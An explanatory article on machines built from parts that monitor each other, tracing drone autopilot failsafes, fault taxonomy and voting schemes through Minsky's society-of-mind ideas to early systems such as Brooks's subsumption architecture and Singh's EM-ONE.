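# Machines made of parts that monitor each other, from Minsky's society of mind to runtime safety monitors

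## What does it mean for the parts of a machine to monitor each other?

Most autonomous machines consist of many parts with separate jobs, and designers can have some parts monitor others. A monitor may compare another part's output with a rule or a second measurement, or just check that the part is still running. If it detects a problem, it can raise an alarm or step in. Aircraft, drones and teams of AI programs all use such arrangements. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the human mind as a society of simple parts called agents, some of which restrain others. Designers hope that monitoring will make the whole machine more reliable than any of its parts, but this depends on how the parts monitor each other, and each monitor is another part that can break.

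### Parts and connections

One example is a drone that carries parcels from a depot to people's gardens. Its route planner, on one computer, works out a list of points in space that avoids buildings and ends at the right address. Its flight controller, on another computer, turns the next point on the list into motor speeds many times a second. The drone has two altimeters, both barometers, which derive its height from air pressure.

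Real drones are divided into parts in much the same way. PX4, an open-source autopilot, has a navigator for autonomous flight and an estimator that combines sensor readings into a best guess of the vehicle's position and tilt. Controllers compute the correction needed to bring the vehicle to its target, and a mixer translates commands such as "turn right" into commands for individual motors. The parts exchange messages over a shared software channel. In one of the two typical hardware layouts in PX4's documentation, a separate companion computer sits beside the flight controller.

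Dividing a machine like this lets people understand, test and replace it piece by piece. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, listed the benefits that programmers expect: separate groups can work with little consultation, one module can change drastically without changes to the others, and a reader can study the system one module at a time. How the machine is divided matters a great deal. Parnas compared two divisions of the same small indexing program. One made each processing step a module, but every module relied on how the program stored its text, so changing the storage meant changing them all. In the other, each module hid a design decision from the rest, and the same change affected only one module. An altimeter that follows this principle hides how it converts pressure into height and sends the flight controller only the height in metres.

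Dividing a machine into parts also helps contain mistakes. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, argues this for language-model agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next and calls software tools to do it. If planning, execution and checking are separate components, a mistake in one stays within a known boundary, and engineers can strengthen the checker without affecting the planner.

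One drawback is that the parts must use the same definitions for the data they exchange. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, distinguishes height above sea level, height above the ground directly below, and height above the home position. Suppose the depot is 50 metres above sea level and the planner requests a height of 60 metres, meaning above the depot. If the flight controller interprets this as height above sea level, the drone flies only ten metres above the depot, at rooftop height. Both parts work as designed, so testing each separately would not reveal the problem. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) makes the general point that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between working parts. Nowaczyk judges that designs that join a slow planning layer to a fast reacting one, as the drone does, usually fail through poor coordination, for example when nobody has settled which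 layer has authority.

Some connections do not appear on the diagram. PX4's modules share the same memory, so a module that writes to the wrong place can corrupt another module's data. If a monitor shares memory with the part it watches, that part's mistakes can corrupt the monitor's data too.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between "fault", "error" and "failure", which are near synonyms in everyday speech. A failure is an externally visible event in which the service that a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

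On the drone, the chain might start when ice blocks the small opening through which the altimeter senses the outside air. This blockage is a fault. While the drone hovers at 40 metres, the trapped air still has the right pressure, so the fault is dormant. Then the planner sets a target of 60 metres. The drone climbs, but the altimeter still reads 40, so the flight controller now has a false height, which is an error. If the controller acts on that height, the drone keeps climbing past its permitted ceiling, which is a failure.

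Whether something is called a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The wrong reading is a failure of the altimeter and a fault in the drone that contains it. Many errors never cause a failure, because the software overwrites the false value before using it or a spare part supplies the right one. Monitoring is a way to stop an error inside the machine before it becomes a failure outside it.

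Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what a system is meant to do, and a written specification can be wrong. Suppose the drone's specification sets the ceiling at 120 metres above the depot, while the law sets it at 120 metres above the ground below. Over a valley, the drone can break the law while meeting every written requirement, and a monitor that uses the same specification will not detect the violation.

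### Monitors and their mistakes

A worker is a part that does a task. A monitor observes another part, checks whether that part's behaviour is acceptable, and may raise an alarm or intervene. One device can play both roles. The flight controller is a worker when something else checks its steering, and a monitor when it checks the planner's route.

A monitor can flag acceptable behaviour, which is a false alarm, or pass unacceptable behaviour, which is a missed fault. Making a check stricter usually reduces missed faults but increases false alarms. If healthy altimeters often differ by a metre or two, a monitor with a limit of one metre will raise many false alarms, while one with a limit of 30 metres will miss a 20-metre error. Checking more often also gives harmless noise more chances to trigger a false alarm. A monitor that compares the altimeters ten times a second makes 12,000 comparisons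 in a twenty-minute flight. If noise pushes the gap past the limit once in 10,000 comparisons, the drone will have an average of 1.2 false alarms per flight.

Designers therefore often have monitors react only to problems that persist. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, PX4 by default treats two satellite receivers as diverging when their positions differ by more than 5 metres horizontally or 10 metres vertically. Before take-off it reports the divergence at once, but in flight it waits until the divergence has lasted two seconds, since a false alarm on the ground causes a delay while one in the air may end the flight. Waiting also carries risk. When a human pilot's radio link drops, the vehicle keeps following the last known stick position until a timeout expires, so PX4 advises a short timeout.

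### Three arrangements

Monitoring arrangements differ in which parts check which. People often use the same name for three of these arrangements, although they require quite different conditions to be useful.

When equal parts vote, they all do the same job and a voter passes on the majority's answer. This relies on redundancy, which means having more parts for a job than the machine needs when all of them work. The drone's two altimeters are redundant, but they cannot form a majority when they disagree. If one reads 60 metres and the other 95, at least one is wrong, but the readings alone are not enough to tell which. A satellite receiver can provide a third height reading. Since measurements seldom match exactly, a voter for numbers can take the middle value. From readings of 60, 61 and 95 metres it passes on 61, whereas the average would be 72. The middle value stays within the range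 of the two good readings, however wrong the third is. With three or more motion sensors, PX4 can use a median in this way to isolate a faulty sensor sooner.

Voting can fail when most of the sensors share the same error. If a change in the weather lowers air pressure near sea level by one hectopascal, two barometric altimeters side by side will both read about eight metres too high. With a third instrument that doesn't have this error, the readings at a true height of 60 metres might be 68, 69 and 60. The voter would then choose 68 and reject the only correct reading. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. The PX4 software handles barometer drift without voting. Where satellite height is available, it uses that as a steady reference to estimate the barometer's bias.

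Even when errors differ, voting can hide how little redundancy remains. If a drone outvotes a dead altimeter without reporting the failure, it flies on with two working height sources, and if those two disagree, there is no majority. Avižienis and colleagues therefore advise combining this kind of error masking with error detection. They also point out that the protective mechanisms themselves need protection, for example by using several copies of the voter.

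In one-way monitoring, a monitor checks a worker and is not checked in return. A simple example is a drone's geofence, which can be a cylinder around the home position with radius R and ceiling H. If the drone is x metres east and y metres north of the home position, at height z, the monitor checks that x² + y² ≤ R² and z ≤ H. The worker here is the route planner, which has to search many possible routes, while the monitor needs only a few multiplications and two comparisons.

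This arrangement is useful because the check is easier than the task. Engineers can test a small monitor far more thoroughly than a planner, and it has fewer places where a mistake could go unnoticed. But its simplicity also limits what it can catch. A monitor that checks only whether a route stays inside the fence will pass a route that runs into a crane there. A monitor that judged the whole route would need something like a planner of its own, and there would be no obvious reason to trust that second planner.

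The monitor also needs accurate information and enough time to act. PX4 lets users choose whether the geofence uses the autopilot's position estimate or data directly from the satellite receiver. If worker and monitor share a wrong estimate, the drone can leave the fenced area while both calculate that it is still inside. PX4's basic geofence acts only after the drone has crossed the boundary, so where crossing is unacceptable, the manual recommends a second boundary further in. For a drone with several rotors, the gap between the boundaries should be at least the stopping distance, v²/2a, where v is the top speed and a is the braking deceleration. With a top speed of 12 metres per second and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the gap should be at least 24 metres, before any allowance for wind.

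In mutual monitoring, two or more parts check each other, and they may do entirely different jobs. The drone's flight controller can check that each point from the planner is within reach and inside the fence, while the planner compares the path flown with the path it requested. The attraction is that both parts are monitored, but each direction needs its own check. ArduPilot checks for a heartbeat, a short message that the ground station sends at regular intervals. ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* explains that a heartbeat's arrival shows only that messages reach the aircraft. The ground station may be receiving nothing back.

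Mutual monitoring needs a way to decide which part is right when two disagree. Suppose the planner reports that the controller has left the route, and the controller reports that the planner has sent an impossible route. A fault in either part could produce both reports. Evidence from a third part may show which one is faulty. Designers can also rank the parts in advance, but this fails when the higher-ranked part is faulty. Or they can choose an action that is acceptable whichever part is right. When its two satellite receivers diverge, PX4 can land the vehicle without establishing which receiver is wrong, though the vehicle then doesn't complete its delivery.

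A chain of one-way monitors can look like mutual monitoring. When ArduPilot's advanced failsafe is on, a second processor ends the flight if the main processor stops communicating. The failsafe software also sends a regular electrical pulse so that an external circuit board can check that the software is still running. Monitoring in such a chain runs in only one direction, and nothing monitors the last part unless the designer adds another monitor.

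### What a monitor can do about trouble

Detection alone does not keep a drone out of a wall. A monitor's possible responses differ in how much they take away from the worker:

- Warn. The monitor informs a person and leaves the worker in charge. This helps only if somebody has time to act. For most failsafes, PX4 by default holds the vehicle in place for a few seconds first, so that the operator can notice and override what comes next.
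- Block. The monitor refuses a command or an output. PX4 can refuse to start the motors when the battery is low, and with an inner boundary set it rejects a planned mission that comes too close to the fence.
- Replace. Another source takes over from the suspect one. PX4 falls back to a second barometer if it detects a fault in the first. ArduPilot can substitute satellite height for a failed barometer, with a margin for its inaccuracy. Under a 914-metre ceiling and the suggested 200-metre margin, the aircraft must then stay below 714 metres.
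- Restart. A watchdog is a monitor that resets a processor when its software hangs. A restart can clear an error but leaves a programming fault in place, ready to act again under the same conditions. ArduPilot's *Independent Watchdog and Crash Dump* warns that a reset in flight "may or may not save the vehicle".
- Hand over. Control passes to a human pilot, a simpler controller or a fixed routine such as returning home or landing.

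The most drastic thing a monitor can do is stop the machine. PX4 ranks its actions by severity: warning, holding position, returning, landing, shutting off the motors, and terminating the flight. When several alarms coincide, it takes the most severe action that any of them triggers. Stopping is seldom harmless for a machine in the air. ArduPilot's ordinary failsafe is meant to save the aircraft, but its advanced version can deliberately crash the aircraft to keep it from straying into other airspace. A machine can also be safe without being reliable, since a drone that lands at every doubtful reading may never hurt anyone but may complete very few deliveries.

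## How did Minsky think a mind made of simple agents keeps itself in order?

Minsky's ideas on this subject grew out of work on a robot. In the late 1960s Minsky, the mathematician Seymour Papert and their students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built one of the first machines to combine a camera with a mechanical hand. According to *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003), its task was to look at a structure of children's building blocks and build a copy. The software consisted of hundreds of small programs with names such as Move, See and Grasp.

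The robot made hundreds of kinds of mistakes. In *Levels of Mental Activities*, Minsky (2005) recalls that it tried to put blocks on top of themselves, or two blocks in the same place. It also had trouble finding the edge between two surfaces that looked almost alike. The team tried a dozen ways of finding edges. None worked well alone, but a combination did better. The programs also ran in stages, from points of light to edges, then regions, then objects. Information flowed only forwards, so later stages could not correct earlier mistakes. The team therefore added paths in the other direction. Once a program had found a few edges, it could guess which block they belonged to and use the guess to search for the rest.

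Minsky and Papert concluded that no single method would be enough, even for stacking blocks. They pictured a problem-solving program as a society of many different processes, while many researchers at the time pictured it as a single explorer wandering from goal to goal. In the mid-1970s they began a book about their idea. Singh quotes their unpublished 1976 draft, in which some agents carry warnings about how other agents' work is going, and some forbid certain thoughts. Papert later turned to education, and Minsky developed the theory alone.

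### Agents and their conflicts

The glossary of Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) defines an agent as any part or process of the mind that is simple enough to understand by itself, and an agency as a group of agents considered in terms of what it can accomplish as a unit. Minsky's main example is Builder, which makes towers out of blocks. Builder looks like an agency with a skill from outside, but section 3.3 explains that inside it only turns on three other agents: Begin, Add and End. Add turns on Find, Put and Get, which rely on agents such as Move and Grasp, and the chain ends with agents that control the arm and hand muscles.

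In section 1.4, Minsky says that an explanation of the mind must not rely on agents that are themselves intelligent. If an agent has to do anything complicated, the theorist must replace it with a group of simpler ones. Otherwise the theory would resemble the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a person hidden inside. This rule excludes the easiest explanation of mental order, a wise supervisor at the top, because the theory would still have to explain what keeps the supervisor in order.

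Closer to Truth's *Minsky's Society of Mind* reports Minsky's view that no part of the brain could know what is happening in all the others, because there is too much to know. A supervisor therefore could not have all the facts. Agents also cannot simply ask each other for reports, because very simple agents have almost no common language. Singh quotes Minsky's argument that the fewer things an agent does, the less likely it is that another agent's activity will correspond to any of them.

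Agents often conflict. While Builder adds blocks to a tower, Wrecker may be trying to knock it down. In section 3.1, Minsky assumes that such conflicts move up to higher-level agents. Builder and Wrecker both belong to Play-with-Blocks, and the longer their conflict lasts, the less able Play-with-Blocks is to suppress rivals such as Play-with-Dolls. If the conflict continues, it weakens Play, and Eat or Sleep may take over. Minsky called this the principle of non-compromise. According to section 3.2, as quoted in an MIT course's *Glossary of Terms*, agents that don't settle a conflict soon lose control to others.

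Minsky applied the same principle to judgements. *Papert's Principle* (Minsky, 1988), an excerpt from the book, describes a group of agents that compare quantities. When a child watches someone pour juice from a wide glass into a tall, thin one, an agent called Tall signals that there is now more juice, while an agent called Thin signals that there is less. An administrative agent above them answers "more" if only Tall is active and "less" if only Thin is active. If both are active, it gives no answer, and the decision passes to another agency, such as one that remembers that nobody added any juice.

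Averaging Tall and Thin would have produced a poor answer. Under non-compromise, their conflict is taken as a sign that neither is a good guide, so there is no need to work out which of them is wrong. One weakness is that the agency that takes over may be unrelated to the task. If Eat takes control, the tower stays unfinished. Another is that agents that make the same mistake do not conflict, so the principle does not protect against common-mode failures.

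### Suppressors and censors

Minsky also proposed agents that act as monitors, some of which guard against mistakes the mind has made before. In section 27.2 he describes the suppressor, which recognises the state of mind that came just before a mistake and blocks the action when that state recurs. Suppose a child has several times knocked over a tower with an elbow while reaching for another block. The suppressor stops the child from making that movement again, and the child has to wait until another way of reaching comes to mind. This protects the tower, but the child loses time and may have to go back several steps.

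A censor acts earlier. It recognises the states of mind that usually lead to the bad idea and redirects the child's thinking while there are still alternatives, which, according to section 27.3, wastes no time. Minsky had drawn the same distinction in slightly different words in *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious* (1980), using the example of a joke the listener has heard before. A late-acting censor must wait for the punch line, while an early-acting one recognises the joke from its opening situation. Minsky explains that to learn to do this, the early censor needs a short-term memory of what has just happened and a long-term memory of the states that led to trouble.

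The long-term memory can become very large, because there are more ways of arriving at the same mistake the further back one goes. Minsky writes that the memory would grow exponentially but gives no figures. Suppose that each state of mind can follow from three others, with no overlaps. A suppressor that waits for the last state before the mistake has to recognise only that state. A censor that acts k steps earlier has to recognise 3ᵏ states, which is 243 for five steps and 59,049 for ten. Minsky therefore doubts that censors alone could solve a complex problem, which also requires a positive plan.

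Minsky (1994), in *Negative Expertise*, argues that knowledge of what not to do may make up much of human skill. The expert systems of the time, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as rules, consisted almost entirely of instructions to do something. Minsky wanted more rules like the one against walking towards a precipice. In the 1980 paper, Minsky speculated that each person might accumulate millions of censors. Minsky concedes that such knowledge never appears in behaviour, and that people cannot find it by introspection because a censor that works well leaves no bad thought to notice. That may explain why psychologists had neglected the subject, but it also makes Minsky's estimate very hard to test, so there is little evidence for it.

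*From Pain to Suffering* (Minsky, 2005) gives a more practical argument for censors. When an established skill fails in some situation, changing the skill may damage everything else that depends on it. It can be safer to leave the skill alone and add a censor for that situation. Programmers often treat old code this way because nobody remembers quite how it works. The argument applies to machines whether or not human minds contain censors.

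Censors can also do too much. Long-range planning begins with rough sketches, and a mind full of active censors would reject each sketch before it could develop. Minsky observes that some experts know so many ways for a project to go wrong that they find it hard to explore anything new. He proposes varying the strictness of the checks over time. A person facing a new problem might first turn most of the checks off and collect ideas, then turn many of them on and examine the ideas sceptically, and finally pursue one idea until some check signals that progress has stopped. This routine avoids the compromise between false alarms and missed faults that a monitor with one fixed limit has to accept at every stage of the work.

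### The B-brain

A suppressor or censor recognises particular mistakes, but some kinds of trouble, such as going round in circles, can occur in almost any task. Minsky proposed handling these by dividing the brain into two parts, A and B. The A-brain connects to the outside world through the senses and muscles. The B-brain connects only to A, taking its inputs from inside A and sending its outputs back into it. Section 6.4 lists things B might learn to recognise and influence, and *Negative Expertise* adds the last three rows below.

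| What B detects in A | What B does |
|---|---|
| A repeats itself | Stops A and makes it do something else |
| A seems disordered or confused | Inhibits that activity |
| A does something that B rates as good | Makes A remember it |
| A is lost in detail | Makes A take a higher-level view |
| A is not specific enough | Directs A to lower-level details |
| A makes no progress towards its goal | Makes A review the goal |
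| A seems to be making things worse | Suppresses A's current agency in favour of another |
| A asks "why" more than three times in a row | Shifts to another agency |

Minsky compares B to a management consultant, who can assess how a client works without knowing the details of the client's profession. B can therefore be much simpler than A, and the same B can supervise A through many different tasks. The scheme works best for signs such as repetition, which B can detect from the pattern of A's activity alone. B needs a standard of success to recognise that A has done something good or is making things worse, and Minsky does not explain where B would get it.

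B also raises false alarms because it has no information about the outside world. Minsky's example is adding a long column of numbers. The task repeats the same step again and again, so B may treat it as a loop and interrupt. Minsky suggests this is why someone used to more variety may find such work boring and hard to concentrate on.

B can miss faults for the same reason. If A misreads a 7 as a 1 and then adds correctly, the pattern of its activity looks normal. Similarly, the flight controller of the drone with ice in its altimeter works normally with a false height, and a B-brain that could observe only the controller would have no other height to compare it with. A B-brain can therefore help with confused or unproductive thinking, but it adds no new evidence about the world.

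*Negative Expertise* introduces the A-brain and B-brain as an example of dividing the mind into "parts that can monitor one another". As Minsky describes them, however, B watches A but A does not watch B. He suggests adding a C-brain to watch B, and so on, but that only makes the one-way chain longer.

If A also watches B, the two monitor each other, and Minsky warns in section 6.4 that if they do this too closely, "the entire system might become unstable." He gives no derivation, but a small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose two parts of a drone estimate its height at 60 and 70 metres, and each repeatedly corrects its own estimate by a fraction k of the gap between them. If the gap is d, the next gap is (1 − 2k)d, because both estimates change. With k = 0.5, both reach 65 metres in one step. With k = 1, they swap values forever. With k = 1.2, they overshoot, and the gap grows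 from 10 metres to 14 and then to 19.6.

If only one part corrected itself, the next gap would be (1 − k)d, which shrinks for any k between 0 and 2. With both correcting, the gap shrinks only if k is below 1. Each part can therefore correct only half as strongly before the system becomes unstable. Delays make overshooting more likely, and Minsky expected them in the brain. According to the glossary, agencies take time to communicate and can represent only a little of the recent past.

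Minsky also worried about oscillation more generally. In *Negative Expertise*, he predicted that a very large, uniform neural network would accumulate too many connections and become paralysed by instabilities. This prediction now looks wrong, since today's language models work despite being very large and fairly uniform. Minsky's remedy was to build several alternative subsystems and insulate them from each other, so that when one failed the rest could continue. Monitoring weakens that insulation, however, because any path that lets a monitor intervene in a worker also lets a faulty monitor disrupt it. Minsky does not say how many such paths a mind can safely have.

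### Critics, selectors and levels of reflection

Minsky developed these ideas further in *The Emotion Machine* (2006), twenty years after *The Society of Mind*. In the 2005 chapter drafts, he uses "critic" as the general name for an agent that recognises a kind of trouble. Critics include suppressors, censors and two new types, correctors and self-controllers. A corrector warns once a dangerous action has begun, for example when a hand is moving towards a flame. A self-controller detects that a person keeps changing their mind and abandoning a plan.

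The main change in the critic-selector model, which Minsky (2005) sets out in *Thinking*, is that a critic recognises a type of problem and activates a way of thinking that may suit it. A suppressor only blocks an action and leaves the mind to find another. If a problem seems familiar, the mind tries an analogy with an earlier one. If it seems unfamiliar, the mind describes it differently. If it is too difficult, the mind divides it into parts, and if nothing works, the person asks for help. Some of these changes in thinking are very large, and Minsky counts emotions among them. He regards anger, for example, as a way of thinking that can cut through a problem that seems hopelessly tangled.

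Several critics may become active at once. The simplest policy is to rank them and follow the one with the highest priority, much as the PX4 autopilot takes the most severe action that any of its alarms triggers. Minsky also considers choosing the most strongly active critic or the one with the most specific advice, or letting critics compete in a kind of market. He expects all of these policies to fail in complicated situations, so he adds higher-level critics that monitor how critics are chosen. When too many critics are active, the mind should describe the problem in more detail, and when too few are active, it should use a more abstract description. After a series of failures, it should switch to a different set of critics.

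*Levels of Mental Activities* extends the B-brain into a stack of levels and illustrates six of them with Joan, a woman crossing a street to deliver a report. She hears a sound and turns her head, which is an instinctive reaction. She recognises an approaching car as a danger, which is a learned reaction. She deliberates about whether to go back or run across, and decides to run. Afterwards she thinks about how she made that decision, which Minsky calls reflective thinking. In self-reflection she judges herself as the person who made it, and considers that her injured knee could have failed. In self-conscious reflection she asks what her friends would have thought of her.

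Each reflective level works on descriptions of what the levels below have recently done. Minsky thinks people mostly use these higher levels when their usual methods fail. Joan, for example, starts to think about how she walks only when her knee stops working properly. Self-observation is limited because looking at a thought may change it, and because no system can describe all its own details at once, so it has to take partial views one after another. Minsky also admits that the boundaries between the levels are indistinct.

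None of the six levels controls all the others. Minsky accepts that such a complex system needs ways to manage itself, but argues that if all control were in one place, a single mistake there could ruin everything. Engineers use several copies of a voter for the same reason. This is a good argument against a single controller, but it doesn't explain how several controllers settle their disagreements.

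The closest thing to clinical evidence in these chapters is the neurologist Antonio Damasio's description of a patient called Elliot. After surgeons removed a brain tumour and parts of his frontal lobes, Elliot still seemed intelligent, but when asked to sort some documents, he might spend the whole day reading one of them. He also showed almost no emotion, and Damasio suggested that this loss might have contributed to his poor decisions. Minsky proposes instead that the operation damaged critics that used to trigger large changes in Elliot's thinking, and that the loss of emotion followed. A worker whose monitor no longer detects when the worker is stuck would behave as Elliot did, but the case fits Damasio's explanation equally well.

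### Objections and replies

The theory contains very little mathematics. In the prologue to *The Society of Mind*, Minsky regrets that the explanations form "tangled webs" and says this may be his own fault for not finding a tidy set of principles. He was later less apologetic. *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), as summarized in *A Minsky Bibliography*, argues that AI is not like circuit theory or electromagnetism, so researchers should stop looking for one unifying principle and build systems from diverse parts, each with its own justification. *Levels of Mental Activities* adds that the search for the simplest theory has served physics well but held psychology back.

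This is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants one equation for the whole mind, but it is a weaker excuse for the lack of mathematics about particular mechanisms. Engineers can often calculate whether two parts that correct each other will settle down, but they need to know how strongly and how quickly each part responds, and Minsky specified neither.

A related objection is that hardly anyone has built what the book describes. Singh, who was working with Minsky, acknowledged in 2003 that few researchers had tried to implement much of the theory, although some had built programs based on parts of it. Singh contrasts it with Soar, a general theory of thinking by the AI pioneer Allen Newell, which had gone through a series of working versions. Singh thinks Minsky's theory was rarely implemented partly because the book presents it in fragments and scatters the more mechanical details through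 the text. Singh also thinks the book was ahead of its time, because few researchers in the 1980s and 1990s could work comfortably across learning, language, perception and action.

Minsky's glossary gives two reasons why nobody had yet simulated the theories: they were "not specified clearly enough", and older computers were too small and slow to simulate enough agents. It adds that suitable machines had recently become available. Since there were still few implementations 17 years later, the unclear specification looks like the more lasting obstacle. A programmer building a B-brain would still have to decide what counts as repetition, how long B should wait before interrupting, and what B should do if the interruption makes things worse.

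Minsky also did not measure how much any of these monitors would improve reliability. Such a measurement would have to count the tasks a monitor ruins as well as those it rescues. Suppose that A gets stuck on a fraction p of its tasks and completes the rest, and that B rescues a fraction r of the stuck tasks but ruins a fraction s of the others. The share of tasks completed then changes by pr − (1 − p)s, so for a given r, the more reliable A is, the smaller s must be for B to help. When A gets stuck on 10 per cent of tasks and B rescues 70 per cent of those, B adds 2.5 completed tasks per hundred if it ruins 5 per cent of the others, but loses two per hundred if it ruins 10 per cent.

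Minsky gave no values for such quantities. In the 1980 paper, he argued that researchers would learn more by starting with experiments on computers rather than on people, to see whether a fragment of a theory can form part of a system that shows mind-like activity. He accepted that success would not prove that human minds work the same way, but saw little point in looking for a mechanism in people until it had been shown to work at all. A working program would show only that a B-brain is possible, but its builders could then run it with and without B on the same tasks and compare the number of failures.

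## Which machines were built this way, and what did their internal monitors do?

Engineers built machines from many simple specialists well before Minsky's book, but in the early ones no specialist checked whether another was working properly. In 1959, Oliver Selfridge of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory described Pandemonium, a design for recognising patterns such as hand-keyed Morse code. He called its parts demons. Feature demons each measured one feature of the input. Each demon above them stood for one possible answer and "shrieked" more loudly the better the features matched, and a decision demon chose the loudest. While learning, the system scored the feature demons by how much they contributed, removed the least useful and made new ones by altering or combining the rest. This improved the demons over time but did not catch individual mistakes, because the decision demon chose the loudest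 shriek even when all were faint.

In Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, specialist modules checked each other's results through a shared store of hypotheses called a blackboard. One module might propose a word from the sounds, another might predict which words could follow it, and another would compare the predictions with the recording. Each hypothesis had a rating, which helped a scheduler decide what to run next. With a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, Hearsay-II interpreted about 90 per cent of its test sentences correctly. Harpy, built at the same university for the same task, compiled all its knowledge into a single network instead and reached about 95 per cent.

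### Brooks's layers

In 1986 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, published the subsumption architecture. In most mobile robots of the time, sensing produced a model of the world, a planner used the model to choose actions, and later stages carried them out. Brooks objected that every stage in this chain has to work before the robot can do anything, and that changing one stage often means changing its neighbours. The central model also has to reconcile conflicting sensor readings, and it goes out of date while the planner is working. Brooks later summed up his alternative by writing that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot can often just look again.

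Brooks divided the control system by behaviour instead. Each layer runs from sensors to motors, and the robot can operate with only the lowest one:

- Avoid. One module stops the robot if sonar detects something directly ahead. Another treats every sonar echo as a push and turns the robot away when the pushes add up to a strong one.
- Wander. A module picks a new heading every ten seconds or so, and another adjusts that heading to allow for obstacles.
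- Explore. The robot looks for open space in the distance and heads for it.

Brooks also outlined higher layers that would build maps and make plans. Every layer consists of modules, which are small machines with a few states and some timers that send each other short messages along fixed wires. Higher layers can read the data of lower ones and interfere with them through two kinds of link. A suppression link connects to a module's input wire, where its message replaces the normal one and blocks others for a fixed time. An inhibition link connects to a module's output wire and blocks messages without replacing them. For example, the wander layer suppresses the avoid layer's turning commands and substitutes its own adjusted heading. The explore layer inhibits wandering while the robot looks around, because movement would make its observations useless.

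The time limit gives the robot some protection against faults. If each suppressing message lasts one second and the wander layer crashes, the avoid layer regains control within a second. But if the wander layer keeps sending bad headings, it stays in control, because the link does not examine what it blocks or lets through. A suppression link is therefore not a suppressor in Minsky's sense, despite its name. The nearest thing to a monitor in Brooks's design is in the explore layer, where one module adds up the robot's actual movements and the path planner uses the total to correct for detours around obstacles.

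Brooks's robot wandered successfully around laboratories and machine rooms, which showed that useful behaviour does not need a central model. Detecting faults, however, often requires at least a small one. If the drone's altimeter is blocked, reading it again gives the same false height. A monitor with a rough model of how fast the drone climbs at a given motor power can detect that the reading should have changed.

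### Executives that check a plan's progress

By the early 1990s several groups had combined fast reactions with planning in three-layer architectures. A controller runs quick feedback loops at the bottom, a planner works slowly at the top, and an executive between them carries out the plan and checks whether it is working. James Firby, then at Yale University, designed an executive that works from packages, each containing a goal, several methods for reaching it and a test of success. If one method fails the test, the executive tries another. Erann Gat, who developed a three-layer architecture at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, argued that a component can be allowed to fail as long as it can detect that it has failed.

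Suppose the drone delivers parcels by lowering them on a line, which works 80 per cent of the time. The executive checks whether the weight has come off the line, and if it hasn't, the drone lands and releases the parcel on the ground, which also works 80 per cent of the time. With a perfect test, the drone delivers 96 per cent of its parcels. If the test misses a quarter of the failures, the figure falls to 92 per cent. The executive's value therefore depends on both a good test and a second method.

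### EM-ONE

An executive checks results in the outside world, but the program described in Push Singh's doctoral thesis, *EM-ONE* (2005), also checks its own reasoning. Minsky supervised the thesis, which presents EM-ONE as a first implementation of the critic-selector model. Singh credits Selfridge's views on adaptation and debugging as an influence. He also compares EM-ONE's networks of critics with Brooks's networks of behaviours, with the difference that most of EM-ONE's behaviours act on the program's own thinking.

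EM-ONE has three layers of critics. Reactive critics propose actions, deliberative critics predict the consequences, and reflective critics look for mistakes in the predictions. Singh described three higher layers but did not build them. Separate "metacritics" choose which critics to run. The critics draw on a library of short stories written in a formal notation, such as one about a robot attaching a stick to a board. As the critics run, the program records which critic started which and what each one added or removed.

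Singh demonstrated the program with two simulated one-armed robots, Green and Pink, and a partly built table. Green's deliberative critics predict that it can attach another leg, but the attempt fails. A metacritic detects the mismatch and starts a reflective critic, which searches the trace. It finds that the prediction did not use a stored story in which a stick must fit beneath the board before a robot can attach it. The reflective critic then adds a check based on that story to the metacritic that assesses predictions. When Green considers the same action again, the program rejects it, and Green calls for help.

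Pink has not seen Green's failed attempt. Pink's critics find two equally good explanations for why Green is holding a stick, and the program happens to choose the wrong one, that Green is dismantling the table. Pink starts to remove a leg. Green objects and repeats its attempt while Pink watches. Pink then lifts the board, and Green attaches the leg.

The reflective critic in this example corrects the cause of a bad prediction, whereas one of Minsky's suppressors would only have blocked the action. But the knowledge it needed was already in the library, and nothing checks the reflective critic itself. If it identified the wrong story as the cause, the program could keep rejecting good actions.

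The demonstration is also weak evidence of reliability. Singh ran its ten scenes separately, entered each starting state by hand and wrote the critics and stories for this scenario, although several critics served in more than one scene. Singh left to future work a proposed comparison of the full program with versions that lacked the reflective layer, or both the reflective and deliberative layers. Singh expected that a much larger system might swing between too many active critics and too few, and would need more critics to stabilize it.

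Singh contrasts EM-ONE with Soar, which starts work on a new subproblem when it reaches one of four kinds of impasse: no rule applies, several rules tie, preferences conflict, or constraints conflict. EM-ONE's critics can look for many more kinds of trouble because they can search a trace. After Singh died in 2006, Bo Morgan, who had built much of the simulated world, continued this line of work. Morgan (2013) lists a 2009 paper on Funk2, a programming language for tracing the activity of a large critic-selector system.

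### The metacognitive loop

Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis of the University of Maryland wanted machines to cope with changes that their designers had not foreseen. *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (Anderson and Perlis, 2005) describes a robot in a driving contest that kept trying to push through a fence it could not detect. A monitor that checked for forward progress could have detected the problem without detecting the fence. Their method, the metacognitive loop, has three steps: note an anomaly (any departure from what the system expected), assess it, and guide a response into place. IBM's autonomic computing programme, which began in 2001, used a similar loop for computer systems, in which a manager monitors a component, analyses the data, plans a change and executes it.

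Perlis's group used the loop in a program that took spoken-style requests to move trains. If a user asked for "the Boston train" and then rejected the program's choice by repeating the request, the original program sent the same train again. The improved version noted the contradiction and chose another train in Boston, or asked for the train's name if there was no other. Its logic works in numbered steps. If a statement and its opposite are both present at one step, the next step records the contradiction, and the program can stop using both statements. In ordinary logic, by contrast, any conclusion follows from a contradiction. The same program does the reasoning and the monitoring, so a fault in it could disable both.

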